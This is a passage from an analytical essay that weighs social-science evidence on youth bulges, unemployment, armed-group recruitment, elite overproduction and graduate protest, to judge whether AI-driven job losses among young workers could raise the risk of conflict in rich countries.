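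This is better evidence for the unemployment path than Bricker and Foley's, because it uses actual changes in unemployment. But firms often stop hiring when they expect trouble, so unemployment may rise because a conflict is coming. Measuring cohorts at birth does not solve this problem.

Gerling's result complicates the comparison with AI because it implies that rising unemployment is less dangerous where there are fewer young people. In the simple model, this means that c grows with S, so rich countries with small youth cohorts would have a low c.

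Ibrahim asked whether a youth bulge is more dangerous where youth unemployment is high. The study covers five kinds of event: peaceful demonstrations, riots, guerrilla wars, coups and civil wars, with civil wars defined by the usual threshold of 25 deaths. Across the whole sample, an extra percentage point of youth share raised the odds of a riot, relative to peace, by about 2%, of a guerrilla war by 4% and of a civil war by 8%. It had no clear effect on demonstrations or coups.

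Ibrahim then compared the fifth of the sample with the highest youth unemployment to the fifth with the lowest. The table shows how much an extra point of youth share changed the odds of each event. Asterisks mark estimates significant at the 5% level.

| | Highest youth unemployment | Lowest youth unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | +20% | −3% |
| Riots | +26%* | −9% |
| Guerrilla wars | +46%* | −8% |
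| Coups | +63% | −12% |
| Civil wars | +26% | 0% |

Youth bulges were associated with violence where young people lacked work, but had no significant effect where young people had jobs. At first sight, this is what the unemployment explanation predicts. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant for riots and guerrilla wars, but not for civil wars.

The effect sizes are not credible, however. If each percentage point of youth share raised the odds of a riot by 26%, a country with high youth unemployment and a youth share of 30% would have about thirty times the odds of one with equally high unemployment and a youth share of 15%. Ibrahim estimates the effects of more than ten factors on five kinds of event from only about 465 country-years in each group. The high-unemployment group would contain about eleven coups if they were as common there as elsewhere. The results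 for the two groups also do not directly show the effect of unemployment in countries with few young people. If anything, they suggest that such countries are relatively safe, as Gerling's result does.

In Ibrahim's high-unemployment group, faster growth in secondary and university enrolment was associated with fewer civil wars where the youth share was low and more where it was high. The estimates imply that the effect changed direction at a youth share of roughly 26%.

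Weber found that strong labour markets generally dampened the effect of a youth bulge on deaths from terrorism and internal conflict. But where youth cohorts were growing and more young people stayed in education after primary school, violence often increased even if youth unemployment was low, so at least some of the effect does not run through unemployment. Weber also warns that the link between age structure and violence is sensitive to how researchers set up their models.

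Together, these studies make it likely that unemployment partly explains why youth bulges are associated with conflict, but none of them measures how much it explains. The more careful results also suggest that unemployment and a large number of young people reinforce each other, which is a reason to expect less violence from job losses in a country with few young people.

### The risk of conflict in the three cases

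If the whole youth-bulge effect carried over to job losses, Urdal's estimate would imply a rise in the risk of a new conflict for each of the three sizes of loss.

The gap in American payrolls since 2022 is equivalent to cohort growth of 8%, or one extra point of youth share, which would raise the risk of civil conflict by 4% to 4.7%. Losing half of young people's jobs in AI-exposed occupations is equivalent to growth of 40%, or almost five points, which would raise the risk by 20% to 25%. The full 150% rise would require the loss of two thirds of all young people's jobs.

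These percentages mean little unless we know how often conflicts begin in such countries. Ibrahim's table of events, which uses Uppsala/PRIO data on civil wars, is the best available starting point. In the tenth of the sample with the smallest youth shares, from 12% to 18%, a new conflict began in about 1% of country-years. The group has about 500 country-years, so that is about five conflicts. Rounding alone means the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%.

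| | Equivalent cohort growth | Youth share | Rise in risk | Yearly chance of a new conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 15% | – | 1% |
| Gap in US payrolls, 2022–26 | 8% | 16% | 4–5% | 1.05% |
| Half the jobs in exposed occupations | 40% | 20% | 20–25% | 1.2–1.25% |
| Two thirds of all jobs | 200% | 35% | 115–150% | 2.2–2.5% |

If 40 rich countries each had a 1% yearly chance of a new conflict, about four conflicts would start among them over ten years. The 8% case would add about one conflict every fifty years, and the 40% case about one every ten years. Most would probably be small. Ibrahim's larger estimate for civil wars, 8% per point of youth share, would raise the risk in the 40% case by about 44%, adding nearly two conflicts every ten years.

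The 1% is probably too high for rich democracies. Ibrahim's group is defined by age structure, so it is likely to include some ageing countries in eastern Europe that were neither rich nor securely democratic. The figure also depends on what counts as a new conflict. Researchers using UCDP's onset data can choose to count a conflict again when it restarts after a gap of anywhere from one to twenty years, and can count several onsets in one country in the same year if the conflicts are separate. Ibrahim used a two-year gap, so a long separatist campaign that paused and resumed could appear more than once. People worried about AI are presumably thinking of countries without such a campaign, where the rate must be lower.

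The raw figures also give little sign that a small rise in the youth share matters in older countries. In the five deciles of Ibrahim's sample with youth shares below about 31%, the yearly rate of new conflicts was 1%, 2%, 0%, 1% and 2%, in order of increasing youth share. It reached 5% or 6% only where the youth share was between 33% and 36%. These figures do not control for other factors such as poverty, and each is based on only a handful of conflicts. Urdal, who did control for such factors, found no threshold. Still, the increases in the 8% and 40% cases come from a curve whose slope depends largely on much younger countries. Urdal's later work with Malmberg found no increase in risk where birth rates had fallen fast. If that is the right comparison, the extra risk in every row of the table could be zero.

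### Why the estimates could be too high or too low

The calculation overstates the risk if much of the youth-bulge effect has nothing to do with jobs. If half of the effect were due to unemployment and the conversion were otherwise correct, the 20–25% in the 40% case would fall to 10–12%.

But the conversion also errs in the opposite direction, because it holds the number of jobs fixed when a cohort grows. In the 40% case, the youth ratio would rise by about 30%. By IZA World of Labor's estimate for rich countries, this would also raise youth unemployment by about 30%, say from 15% to 20%. If AI eliminated 28.5% of young people's jobs and they all kept looking for work, the rate would rise from 15% to 39%. A real youth bulge of that size therefore involves much less joblessness than the job loss it is meant to match. Since most people in these large cohorts found work, their conflict record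 could hide a strong effect of unemployment.

In a rough calculation that attributes only a tenth of Urdal's effect to unemployment, the job loss would still raise the risk of conflict by about two thirds, nearly three times the increase in the table. In poor countries, a rise in the youth share from 15% to 35% goes with about four extra points of youth unemployment. Each of those points would therefore add about 2% to the risk, and the job loss adds 24 points.

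That figure is unreliable because it stretches an estimate based on four points of unemployment to 24, and it applies an effect from poor countries with many young people to rich countries with few, where Gerling's result suggests that unemployment does less harm. Still, it means that finding that little of the youth-bulge effect runs through unemployment would not prove that mass joblessness is safe. Its safety depends on how unemployed young people behave when the youth population is not unusually large. Studies of age structure contain little information about that, because they mostly compare countries where large cohorts had at least some kind of work.

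## Unemployment and recruitment into armed groups

Studies of individuals, districts and municipalities are better evidence than comparisons between countries of what young men do when they lose work. Poorer prospects seem to make fighting more attractive to farm workers in places where an armed group is already recruiting. But researchers who compared local unemployment with insurgent attacks in three wars found fewer attacks where unemployment was higher. Neither finding is strong evidence about people who lose, or never get, an office job.

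### The decision to join

The opportunity-cost account treats joining an armed group as a choice between two livelihoods. In its simplest form, a person joins if

g + m > y + r.

Here g is what the group offers in pay, food, protection or loot, and m is the value the person places on the cause, which is negative for anyone who opposes it. On the other side, y is the income the person would give up by joining, and r is the cost, in money, of risks such as death, injury and prison.

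Suppose a group offers a young man the equivalent of $60 a week. He does not care about the cause and would want $30 a week to accept the risk.

| His situation | Income given up | Income given up plus risk | Joins for $60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job paying $100 | $100 | $130 | No |
| Same job after a 20% pay cut | $80 | $110 | No |
| No job and no support | $0 | $30 | Yes |
| No job, $40 of support that stops if he joins | $40 | $70 | No |
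| No job, $40 of support that continues if he joins | $0 | $30 | Yes |

Support for an unemployed man deters him from joining an armed group only if he would lose it by joining. Unemployment benefit usually meets this condition, because claimants have to report regularly and look for work, which a full-time fighter cannot easily do. In the United States, however, eligibility depends on past earnings, so a graduate who never found a first job usually gets nothing. His parents are more likely to support him, and few parents would continue if their son left to fight.

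A lost job can change the other terms too. The risk r includes the future earnings a person would lose by going to prison, which are higher for someone who expects a good career, even if that person has no job now. *Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen and colleagues, 2009) makes this point about people outside the labour force. Those prospects survive an ordinary recession, but if AI permanently eliminates an occupation, r falls along with y. The value of the cause, m, may rise if the person blames the government. The group's offer, g, could move either way, although having more jobless men to recruit lets the group pay each of them less, and a poorer district leaves it less to steal.

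The same reasoning applies to a whole population. Each person has a threshold wage, the lowest at which they would rather work than fight. If N people might join, and F(w) is the share of them whose threshold is no higher than the going wage w, the number of fighters is N × (1 − F(w)). When the wage drops, it falls below more people's thresholds, so more of them fight.

The number of additional recruits depends on who loses work. Suppose that, of 10,000 young men, 50 would join an armed group if they had no income and the rest would never join. If 2,000 of the 10,000 lose their jobs at random, about ten will join. If the 50 are all farm labourers and the lost jobs are all in offices, none will join.

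Berman and colleagues also list the account's assumptions, which do not hold in every war. These are that people cannot hold a job and fight at the same time, that fighting takes little skill, and that the group is short of recruits.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

The best-known test within one country comes from Colombia, where left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government were all fighting in the 1990s. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2008) used data on more than 900 municipalities from 1988 to 2005 to test whether violence grew faster in coffee-growing areas when coffee prices fell, and in oil-producing areas when oil prices rose. This comparison controls for lasting differences between municipalities and for anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

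Growing coffee takes many more workers than producing oil. A fall in the coffee price should therefore lower rural pay and make it cheaper for armed groups to recruit, while a rise in the oil price gives them more to steal without creating many jobs. In Colombia, paramilitaries stole oil by drilling many holes in the country's main pipeline.

Coffee prices fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003, largely because Vietnam and Brazil were exporting more. In a 2013 study, Dube and Vargas estimated that the fall led to 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks and 14% more war deaths in the average Colombian coffee municipality, relative to areas without coffee. Wages and hours also fell more in coffee areas. Oil prices rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks in the average oil municipality rose by an extra 14% relative to areas without oil.

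Dube and Vargas also checked whether falling coffee prices caused violence by pushing farmers into growing coca, the raw material for cocaine. Satellite images showed no extra coca planting in coffee areas. The evidence for the direction of the coffee effect is therefore fairly convincing, but its size is uncertain. Their 2008 draft estimated that the same fall in price increased guerrilla attacks by only 4% and paramilitary attacks by 7%. Even the larger estimates are modest in absolute terms. The average municipality had about one guerrilla attack every two years, so an 18% increase would add about one attack every eleven years.

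Dube and Vargas also report that both the guerrillas and the paramilitaries recruited rural workers. The paramilitaries reportedly paid more than the official minimum wage, while some former guerrillas said they had received no salary, only food, clothes and occasional payments. The guerrillas had between 20,000 and 26,000 members and the paramilitaries more than 15,000. Together they made up about one Colombian in a thousand, which shows that a long war can require few fighters.

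The theory behind the study focuses on wages relative to the wealth that armed groups can seize. AI that replaces entry-level workers raises profits and reduces demand for their labour, so it resembles an oil boom more than a coffee slump, but only loosely. Armed groups can steal oil from a pipeline or extort royalties from a mayor, but they would struggle to seize a software company's profits.

### Giving former fighters other work

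Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan tested the idea in a trial, published in 2016, with more than a thousand former fighters in Liberia who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. An aid organisation offered a randomly selected group farm training, counselling, and tools and supplies. Fourteen months after the programme ended, the men who had accepted were farming more, earning more and spending about a fifth less time on illicit work, though few had given it up completely.

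War had broken out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, and recruiters were looking for Liberians with combat experience. Men who had accepted the farming programme showed less interest in going to fight there. Those who were expecting a cash payment in place of supplies they had not received cut back most on both illicit and mercenary activity. This fits the model well, because leaving would have put the payment at risk. Training without the supplies seems to have achieved little.

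Because the men were selected for payment at random, this study is the strongest evidence that earnings affect the decision to fight. But they had all fought before and recruiters were nearby, so many of them must have been close to joining. Most young people are not, and the same payment would make no difference to someone who would never have joined.

### Price shocks in other countries

Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, combined 46 studies that, like the Colombian one, use changes in world prices. The average effect on conflict was almost exactly zero, because higher farm prices reduced conflict while higher oil and gas prices increased it.

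Higher prices also increased conflict around minerals that people dig by hand, such as alluvial diamonds. The opportunity-cost account would suggest the opposite, since digging by hand employs many people and a higher price should keep them at work. But armed groups can easily steal diamonds, and the temptation to do so seems to have outweighed the effect of the extra work. Higher farm prices do not always reduce conflict either. Blair and colleagues cite a study that linked higher banana prices to more conflict only where large plantations grew the fruit.

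Most of these studies concern places where some fighting was already likely. Researchers disagree more about whether price shocks start new wars. Bazzi and Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, found that even large shocks in high-risk countries do not. Wars were somewhat shorter and less deadly when prices rose, so income seemed to affect ongoing wars more than the outbreak of new ones.

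Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, challenges this result using Bazzi and Blattman's own data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. The dispute is over how to combine the prices of a country's exports into one index. Bazzi and Blattman weighted each price by its share of the country's recent exports, so the weights change over time. Suppose a country exports coffee and cocoa, and the logarithms of their prices are 5 and 3. If each makes up half of exports, the index is 4. If the country shifts to 30% coffee and 70% cocoa, the index drops to 3.6, as though prices had fallen by a third, although neither price has changed. A country heading for war may well change what it exports before the fighting starts, which would move the index even if prices stayed the same.

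When Ciccone held the weights in the price index constant, a rise in farm prices of one standard deviation, a typical swing, cut the chance of a new civil war by about 30%. With changing weights, the effect was generally less than half as large and not statistically significant. Both results cover only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. Ciccone has the better argument about the index, since the question is what happens when prices change. But the evidence is not overwhelming, because even in sub-Saharan Africa, where the estimated effect is largest, the combined effect over three years is almost exactly at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

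### Unemployment and attacks in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines

A fall in the coffee price lowers the earnings of people who mostly still have work, so its effects are only indirect evidence about unemployment. Direct evidence was so thin in 2010 that Christopher Cramer, reviewing it for the World Bank, found little basis for the common belief that unemployment is a main cause of violence. Few countries at war had usable unemployment figures.

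Berman and colleagues matched surveys of unemployment to military records of attacks in 99 Iraqi districts between 2004 and 2007, about 365 Afghan districts in 2008 and 2009, and 78 Philippine provinces between 1997 and 2006. They then compared each place with itself over time, allowing for national trends.

In the Philippines, Iraq and Afghanistan, insurgents attacked government and allied forces less when unemployment was higher. The finding is firm for the Philippines and weaker for the other two countries. If unemployment and attacks were unrelated, three such results together would occur by chance at most about 2% of the time. In Sadr City and two other large Baghdad districts, violence fell as unemployment rose in 2004–05, then rose as unemployment fell over the next two years.

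Berman and colleagues write that in Iraq, a rise in unemployment from 10% to 11% was associated with a fall in attacks of about three times the average number. A fall that large cannot be right and looks like a slip in units, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size.

"Do Working Men Rebel?" offers several possible explanations for why areas with higher unemployment had fewer insurgent attacks. Checkpoints and blast walls may reduce attacks while also keeping people from work. Government forces may be able to buy tips more cheaply from poor households. Insurgents may also prefer to fight over prosperous areas, where there is more to take.

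Berman and colleagues tested these explanations by looking at how often attacks on soldiers or police also killed civilians, which insurgents generally try to avoid. In Iraq, about 92% of attacks killed no civilians. In crowded districts, however, attacks killed civilians more often when unemployment was high, perhaps because insurgents found it harder to choose when to attack. This pattern is consistent with checkpoints or informers hindering the insurgents, but not with angry, jobless residents sheltering them.

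Berman and colleagues accept that unemployment may have produced some extra recruits whose effect was too small to detect. Their data count attacks, not volunteers, and a group that already has enough men will not attack more often just because others are willing to join. The study is good evidence that unemployment was not the main cause of attacks in the three wars it covers, but it does not show whether jobless men were more likely to volunteer.

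### Why the results differ

The difference comes partly from what caused the hardship. Coffee prices moved because of frosts in Brazil and planting in Vietnam, which had nothing to do with Colombia's war. In Iraq, soldiers' attempts to stop the violence may themselves have put people out of work, which makes the effect of unemployment hard to isolate. Colombia's result is therefore the better guide to how recruits respond to lower earnings, although it concerns reduced pay and hours more than joblessness.

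The type of work matters as well. The International Growth Centre's *Food fights*, a summary of research on Africa, reports that higher world food prices reduce large-scale conflict in farming areas and increase it in towns. Higher prices raise farmers' incomes but also raise living costs for townspeople, who buy their food. None of these studies examines the loss of office work, and programmers differ from coffee pickers in more than income, since coffee pickers often live in the countryside where the guerrillas recruit.

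The studies also come mostly from places where armed groups were already recruiting. In the model, g is close to zero if no group exists, and r is very high in a strong state with effective police. Losing a job changes neither value. The countries in Blair and colleagues' sample were on average 40% as wealthy as the world average and about two-thirds more prone to conflict, so they are a poor guide to a rich country without an insurgency.

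A large enough job loss could matter even if very few of the people affected were willing to fight. The United States has roughly 17 million people aged 22 to 25. Suppose the share of them working in exposed occupations matches the share in the payroll records. If AI removed half of those jobs and nobody found other work, about 3.5 million of them would be out of a job. If one in a thousand of those were willing to fight, that would be 3,500 people, not far short of the smaller of Colombia's two guerrilla groups. But they would be scattered across the country without weapons, commanders or territory, which the Colombian groups had spent decades acquiring.

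### Recruits and displaced office workers

The fighters in this research were mostly poor men from the countryside, and Urdal and Barakat found that large cohorts of young men posed the greatest risk of conflict where few had been to secondary school. So far, AI has most affected young Americans who worked, or hoped to work, in software, customer service and other office jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that women are, on average, more exposed to AI than men. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, young women's employment has been falling faster than young men's.

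Exposure rises with education too. Eloundou and colleagues, whose scores the payroll study uses, found that people with degrees were more exposed than people with no formal qualifications, though people who had started college but not finished were also highly exposed. Women made up a substantial minority of Colombia's largest guerrilla force. But a graduate of either sex usually has more to lose than a farm labourer, better chances of finding other work and parents who can help. Unless disappointment raises m a great deal, joining an armed group will look far from worthwhile to most displaced office workers.

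Young workers displaced by AI may take jobs that other people would have had. A graduate who settles for a shop job, for example, leaves one fewer for school-leavers. If AI removed half of young people's jobs in exposed occupations, 28.5 of every 100 young workers would be looking for other work, while 43 would already have jobs in less exposed occupations. If those occupations did not grow and employers always preferred the displaced office workers, two-thirds of the 43 would end up without work. The total would be the same as if the displaced workers had found no jobs, but almost all of those without work would come from less exposed occupations. Those occupations employ more of the men with little schooling whom the recruitment studies describe.

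The effect may be milder. Many displaced women would look for work in care, teaching or shops, and would rarely compete with men for construction jobs. There is also little sign so far that the process is speeding up, as the share of employed recent graduates in jobs that do not usually require a degree has not risen since the end of 2025. However, the weak employment that Ozimek and Goldschlag found among young non-graduates could mean that graduates are pushing them out. It could also come from the general hiring slowdown, so nobody can yet tell how much displacement is taking place.

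Even if former call-centre employees commonly took warehouse jobs from other workers, crime would be a more likely result than civil war. The American studies that Berman and colleagues review link lower pay and higher unemployment to more crime, and a man who loses warehouse work can steal without joining a rebel army or having a cause.

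## Graduates without suitable jobs as a source of revolt

The young people AI has affected most so far have little in common with the farm labourers and former fighters in the recruitment studies, but one version of the youth-bulge theory is about people like them. Urdal notes that Choucri considered high unemployment among educated young people one of the most destabilising conditions any regime can face. Graduates without suitable work have a reason to be angry, and they know how to organise. Mounk, in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, quotes Huntington's view that people who left school after the primary years cause frequent but minor unrest, secondary-school graduates plan coups, and university graduates "prepare revolutions".

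The anger comes from relative deprivation. In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), Gurr distinguished between people whose expectations rise while their prospects stay the same and people whose prospects worsen while their expectations stay the same. Expanding universities without creating more professional jobs raises expectations, while AI mostly worsens prospects. A student who chose computer science in early 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, based their expectations on a job market that had changed by the time they graduated. Most of the evidence on jobless graduates comes from countries where education was expanding, so it may not fully apply to job losses from AI.

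### Blocked careers before revolutions

Goldstone found the same sequence before upheavals in Tudor England, eighteenth-century France, late Tokugawa Japan, modern Iran and the Soviet Union. The number of highly educated young people rose quickly, while elite positions remained few and partly closed to newcomers. Because the central authorities controlled advancement, people who were shut out turned against them.

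The Soviet Union is the closest of these cases to job losses from AI, because its population was barely growing. Goldstone describes an economy that slowed almost to a standstill between 1970 and 1991 while the country trained too many young men in technical subjects. Most ended up in blue-collar jobs, partly because the Communist Party restricted entry to management. They were one of several pressures on the regime, along with crowded cities, a youth bulge in Central Asia and tension over Russian migration to the other republics. The government in Moscow fell with very little bloodshed, so blocked careers may have helped to end the regime without causing a civil war in Russia.

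All five cases ended in upheaval, so they are poor evidence of how often graduates without suitable jobs cause it. The list leaves out countries that trained too many graduates and stayed calm. Choucri's review of 45 conflicts has the same weakness.

### Turchin's surplus elites

Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, developed Goldstone's account into a theory of elite overproduction, in which a society has more people seeking wealth and power than positions for them. Some of those shut out form a counter-elite and mobilise discontented workers against the people in charge. According to *Using AI to model future societal instability* (2025), Turchin sees the rise of Donald Trump's movement as a current example.

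Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, explain how to measure the danger. Their Political Stress Indicator multiplies three terms:

- mass mobilisation = (1/w) × (urban share of the population) × (share aged 20 to 29)
- elite mobilisation = (1/ε) × (e/s)
- state distress = (public debt/GDP) × (share of people who distrust the government)

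Here w is the typical wage and ε is the average elite income, both divided by GDP per head. The elite's share of the population is e, and s is the number of government employees per inhabitant. The formula accounts for a youth bulge through the share of people in their twenties, though that share has not grown in the United States for two decades.

The elite divides whatever output is left after wages, so ε = (1 − λw)/e, where λ is the share of the population in the labour force. Substituting this into the second term gives

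elite mobilisation = e² / [s(1 − λw)].

Suppose workers receive 60% of output and an elite of 2% of the population receives the rest. The elite's average income is then 20 times GDP per head (0.4/0.02). If the elite doubles to 4% of the population, its average income falls to 10 times GDP per head and twice as many people compete for the same number of government posts, so the term quadruples.

The theory fits AI better than its formula does. The formula counts only government jobs as positions, so a hiring freeze at law firms and software companies leaves s unchanged. If AI raised output while typical pay stood still, w would fall and mass mobilisation would rise. In the model, low wages also enlarge the elite over time, because they leave more profit from which people can become rich. But the model counts a graduate who cannot find a first office job as a worker, if at all, and not as a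 frustrated member of the elite. *Small Wars Journal* (2025) nonetheless applies the theory directly to AI, warning that a collapse in elite employment could be politically catastrophic for the United States. It also expects many workers to feel that the educated deserved it. If so, displaced graduates would have trouble recruiting the mass following that both Goldstone and Turchin consider necessary.

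### Turchin's forecast and its critics

In 2010, Turchin predicted in the journal *Nature* that instability would grow in the United States and western Europe over the next decade, even though protests and riots had been declining for years. Turchin and Korotayev later checked the forecast against counts of events up to 2018. In the United States, anti-government demonstrations and riots each became roughly ten times as frequent after 2010, and Britain followed a similar pattern.

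The forecast was right about the direction of unrest, but this is weak support for the theory. Most of the increase was in peaceful protest. American demonstrations were five times as frequent as riots after 2010, whereas riots had dominated the unrest of the 1960s. Protest also rose at about the same time in France, Italy and Spain, for which nobody had built the full model. Earlier peaks in those countries came at different times, so the shared timing suggests a common cause, such as the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis. The indicator also combines pay, debt, distrust and elite competition, so its success could not show that frustrated elites were responsible.

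Turchin did not count the American elite, but calculated its size and income from the relative wage. In *The structural-demographic theory revisited* (2023), Oana-Maria Georgescu, an economist at the European Central Bank, replaced these calculated figures with data. In Turchin's model, elite income peaks around 1987 and then falls steeply, but the share of national income going to the richest fifth of households rose throughout. With census figures, the Political Stress Indicator stayed flat instead of climbing after 2010.

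Law is a useful test because it is a traditional route into the American elite. Enrolment in law schools fell relative to the population after 2009. In 2011, law graduates' incomes were down to 75% of their level before the financial crisis, but by 2019 they had reached 154% of it. Protest was increasing in years when fewer people were training as lawyers and new lawyers were earning more, the opposite of what the theory would suggest.

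Georgescu's measures have problems too. The richest fifth of households is much larger than the group Turchin has in mind, and its share of income does not measure how many people hoped to join it and failed. Georgescu also found that the indicator's other variables explained only about 18% of the variation in demonstrations. Georgescu left the elite measures out of that calculation because they move almost exactly with the relative wage, so the result is little evidence for or against elite overproduction.

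Turchin rejects the charge that the theory lacks support, arguing in *On Testing Theories in History* that elite overproduction has done well in empirical tests and in *Why Theory Is Important* that the variables follow from the theory and were not chosen to fit the data. The second argument answers the complaint about Turchin's choice of variables, but not Georgescu's objection to how Turchin measured them. Independent tests are rare. Of 35 works on the theory listed in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, only two set out to test it, and one is Turchin and Korotayev's assessment of Turchin's own forecast. Mounk accepts that a wide gap between graduates' expectations and their jobs was destabilising in India in the 1970s and Egypt in the 2000s, but doubts that it explains American politics.

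### Schooling and armed conflict

If educated young people were especially dangerous, countries that expanded their schools and universities quickly should have had more wars. Barakat and Urdal tested this in *Breaking the waves?* (2009), a study of 120 countries from 1970 to 2000. Many poor countries had no reliable education figures for the earlier years, so the researchers used estimates worked back from later data. Most people finish school when young, so the schooling of 50-year-olds in 2000 shows roughly how much schooling 20-year-olds had in 1970, after allowing for deaths.

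In low- and middle-income countries, large cohorts of young men raised the risk of conflict most where schooling was low. Barakat and Urdal found no evidence that rapid growth in secondary or university education added to that risk. Both results fit Collier's view that schooling makes young men more expensive to recruit.

Two details complicate that reading. Schooling did not reduce the risk of conflict from large youth cohorts in mainly agricultural countries, perhaps because it adds little to what a farm worker earns. Urdal also reports that educating women probably reduces the risk further, although uneducated women seldom fight. Schooling levels may therefore partly reflect how well a country is run.

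The reassuring finding about universities is an average over countries where employers wanted the new graduates and countries where they did not, so it does not show what happens when graduates cannot find work. Ibrahim linked rising enrolment to civil war only where large youth cohorts lacked work, but Weber linked it to violence even where youth unemployment was low.

### Schooling and protest

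Filipe Campante and Davin Chor asked whether people protest more when they earn less than their education would lead them to expect. Campante and Chor (2011), in *The People Want the Fall of the Regime*, used the World Values Survey, which has put the same questions to people in 84 countries. They worked in three steps:

1. They predicted which tenth of the income distribution each person would be in from education, age, sex, occupation, employment status and other characteristics.
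2. They subtracted this prediction from the person's actual position. Someone in the fourth tenth whom they expected to be in the sixth has a shortfall of two.
3. They tested whether education was more strongly linked to protest among people with a shortfall. Protest meant joining demonstrations, boycotts or unofficial strikes, or occupying buildings, and the survey recorded whether people had done each, might do it or never would.

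An income shortfall of two tenths, about one standard deviation, widened the difference in protest between a university graduate and someone who had not finished primary school by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It had no such effect on signing petitions, or on voting in the main estimates. Age made no consistent difference, so in these data the combination of schooling and disappointing income mattered more than youth.

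Campante and Chor's prediction of income takes account of occupation and employment status, so they compare an unemployed graduate with other unemployed graduates, and one who works in a shop with other graduates in similar jobs. Their shortfall therefore mostly measures low income within a given position. If AI pushes graduates out of office work and into shops, or out of work altogether, the shortfall would not capture much of their loss. Protesters might also earn less because they protest, though Campante and Chor point out that this would not easily explain why the link is stronger among the educated.

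They interpret the result through opportunity cost. Education gives people skills that are useful both at work and in politics, and when work pays badly for those skills, people lose less by using them in politics. They argue that grievance alone would also make people sign more petitions. This is reasonable, but anger probably accounts for more of the result than they allow. Their main estimates show the same pattern for boycotts, which take hardly any time, although the effect on boycotts disappeared in one of their checks.

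### The Arab uprisings

The uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010 seemed to fit this account. Between 1980 and 2010, average schooling among people aged 15 and over rose from 3.2 to 7.3 years in Tunisia and from 2.6 to 7.1 years in Egypt. Mohamed Bouazizi, the street vendor whose self-immolation set off the protests, was not a university graduate, but many people believed he was, and the rumour spread easily because so many Tunisian graduates lacked work.

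Campante and Chor, in *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?*, compared countries over five-year periods between 1990 and 2009. National leaders were more likely to lose office when unemployment was high, especially if schooling had also been rising. A rise in unemployment of about six percentage points was associated with a 36% higher probability of a change of leader. About 70% of that increase was linked to unemployment alone and 30% to its combination with rising schooling. The changes of leader include ordinary election defeats, so the result covers political turnover in general, not only revolt.

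The usual youth bulge, a large share of adults aged 15 to 24, explains the uprisings poorly. That share had fallen considerably since 1980 in Tunisia, Jordan, Algeria and Morocco. But the share aged 25 to 39 had grown considerably in every country with a significant uprising. Many people in that age group would have spent years failing to find the work they had trained for. If AI closed off first jobs for successive cohorts, the number of people in the same position would grow in a similar way.

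Disappointed graduates were only part of the movement. In a poll in Egypt in April 2011, 64% of those who said they had taken part gave low living standards or a lack of jobs as their main reason, while 19% cited a lack of democracy. Of everyone polled, 41% said they had trouble feeding their families or buying essentials. An essay published by the Economic Research Forum, a research network in Egypt, attributes the uprisings to the gap between expectation and reality rather than to hardship itself, but the poll cannot distinguish between these two causes.

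Schooling and unemployment together do not make revolt likely. Nineteen countries outside the Middle East had above-median schooling gains and above-median unemployment, and 13 of them changed leaders between 2005 and 2009. Only two of the eight such countries in the Middle East did. Most of the 19 were democracies, so voters could remove a government without an uprising. Of the 19, only Kazakhstan had a government comparably undemocratic to those in the Middle East, and Campante and Chor wrote that instability there would not shock them. Kazakhstan had deadly riots in January 2022, although a rise in fuel prices set them off.

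### Why the studies disagree

Barakat and Urdal suggest that schooling makes a country safer, while Campante and Chor link it to protest. The table lists their results alongside related ones.

| | What happened | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barakat and Urdal | Armed conflict | Men's secondary schooling | More schooling, smaller effect of a large male cohort |
| Barakat and Urdal | Armed conflict | Rapid growth of secondary or university education | No added risk |
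| Urdal (2006) | Terrorism | Youth bulge with growing higher education | Higher risk |
| Ibrahim | Civil war | Growing enrolment where youth unemployment was high | Higher risk only at high youth shares |
| Campante and Chor | Protest | Schooling with lower income than expected | More protest |

Part of the explanation is that schooling affects war and protest differently. It gives people more to lose by joining an insurgency, but it also helps them spread a message and organise a protest, and in most countries educated people protest more.

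The studies also measure different things. Barakat and Urdal looked at how much schooling people had, while Campante and Chor looked at what people earned given their schooling. More graduates might make a country safer if they find good jobs and more restless if they do not. On this reading, the loss of graduate jobs to AI is more likely to increase protest than to start a war. Protest can still lead to war, as it did in Syria after the government used force against the 2011 protests. But that escalation depended on the state's response, and data ending in 2000 cannot show how often it happens.

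### What AI changes

When universities expand too fast, governments can slow the expansion or, as several Arab governments did, hire the surplus graduates. AI can create a similar surplus without any expansion, by lowering the value of degrees that people have already spent years earning and cannot resell.

The disappointment may be greatest for graduates who chose their courses before they knew what AI could do. Later students can expect less, choose other subjects or skip university, so relative deprivation could fade even if the jobs never come back, though joblessness itself would continue to hurt each new cohort.

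AI also affects many countries at once. Urdal describes emigration as an escape valve for countries with large youth cohorts, and in one survey almost half of young Arabs wanted to leave because of concerns over jobs and education. A Tunisian engineer could hope for work in France, but moving helps much less if French firms have also stopped hiring beginners. But people who see the same job losses everywhere may come to regard them as normal. We cannot tell which is more likely from Campante and Chor's method, because it measures income against that of similar people. If all graduates' pay fell together, few would show a shortfall.

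Finally, AI gives people something specific to blame. At American graduation ceremonies in May 2026, audiences booed speakers who mentioned it. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, reports that a University of Central Florida audience booed a property executive who called AI "the next industrial revolution" in front of arts and humanities graduates. The booing shows hostility to AI, but not how many graduates share it or whether they blame AI companies, employers or the government for weak hiring.

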